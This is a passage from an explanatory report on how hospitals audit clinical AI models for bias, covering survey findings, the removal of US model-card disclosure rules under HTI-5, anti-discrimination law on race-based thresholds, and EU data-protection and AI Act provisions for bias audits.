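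Healthcare Dive reported, citing a study, that 44% of hospitals evaluated their models for bias. That matches the share that checked all or most of their models in 2023, so the two reports may differ only in what they count.

These figures probably overstate how much auditing takes place. The hospitals reported their own practice, about half of those invited did not answer, and a "bias" evaluation could mean anything from a full comparison of error rates to a glance at a vendor's summary. Three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating AI, and a quarter named four. Sharing responsibility may bring in more expertise, but it can also leave each body assuming that another has done the check.

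Chang and colleagues found that larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals, which tend to have more resources, were more likely to evaluate models on their own data. The earlier study's researchers warned of a "rich-get-richer" effect, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that depend on their health-record vendor's models and seldom test them are more likely to use a biased model without knowing it.

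Even well-funded organisations may have nowhere to run bias checks. In one survey, 93% of health systems used AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it (Pennic, 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*).

Checks designed for risk scores also cover a shrinking share of the AI hospitals use. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, mostly to write notes from recorded consultations. Checking these tools for bias requires the paired tests used on language models. In its survey, the American Hospital Association (2026) now asks hospitals separate questions about evaluating predictive and generative AI. It also asks for how many of their tools they have information on development and testing.

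### American rules on transparency

Hospitals may soon have less of that information. Since January 2025, companies whose certified record software includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists several, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that companies had to disclose whether the tool used particular demographic data and describe its training and testing data. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures, often called model cards, to a nutrition label.

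On October 26, 2026, ONC, the federal office that certifies the software, finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes the model card requirement. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC gave two reasons in the earlier proposal, a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC significantly scaled back its other plans, but Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that the model card requirement is being removed.

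Most of ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on December 27, 2026, 60 days after publication. A few parts take effect on January 1, 2027. The disclosure requirement is therefore still in effect in early December, and hospitals have a short time to download the model cards for tools they already use.

A line in a model card stating that the model predicts cost, or that it takes race as an input, can save an auditor weeks of work, though ONC may be right that few doctors read the card before acting on an alert. After December, a hospital that wants this information may have to secure it by contract.

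Other federal oversight is divided among several agencies. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices before sale, while other agencies handle software certification, payment, privacy and misleading claims. No single agency follows a model from development through years of use. The paper's review of 22 studies found too little monitoring after launch and a failure to analyse bias in subgroups.

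### American law on discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which covers nearly every American hospital. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies this ban to decision tools. From May 2025, hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. In judging whether efforts are reasonable, the department said it could consider a hospital's size, the developer's disclosures, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. The department can revise the rule, so a hospital should check the current text.

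A hospital could have fulfilled its duty to identify tools and still missed the health-cost algorithm, because that algorithm did not use race as an input. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but someone has to find the bias first.

Setting a different threshold for each race carries a separate legal risk. The hospital would be treating patients with the same score differently because of their race, even if its purpose was to equalize sensitivity. The 2024 rule does not ban every use of race in a decision tool. But in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions under the Constitution and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which also covers hospitals that take federal money. In April 2025, a presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against policies that are neutral as written but have unequal effects.

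Together, these make an explicit racial threshold easier to challenge and federal action over an unintended gap less likely. It is still uncertain how a court would treat a threshold that corrects a proven medical error. A hospital should first consider replacing a faulty label, improving a measurement or lowering the threshold for everyone, because these changes can reduce a racial gap without applying different rules to patients by race. It should take legal advice before using separate thresholds.

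### European law on sensitive data

In Europe, auditors may have trouble getting permission to use the data they need. The EU's data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin and health as special categories, and generally forbids processing such data without a specific legal basis. Age and sex are not special categories, so comparing patients by age or sex is simpler.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the developer of a high-risk system, by exception, process special categories of data to find and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be enough for the task. The developer must limit access to the data, protect them with measures such as pseudonyms, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

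Much medical AI counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, either because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment or because it sorts emergency patients by urgency. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk rules to emergency triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The original Act also has an exception that allows only developers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias. The Commission proposed extending it to organisations that use AI systems, including hospitals. A hospital that wants to audit a bought model by ethnicity therefore needs to check which version applies, and may need another legal basis for using the data.
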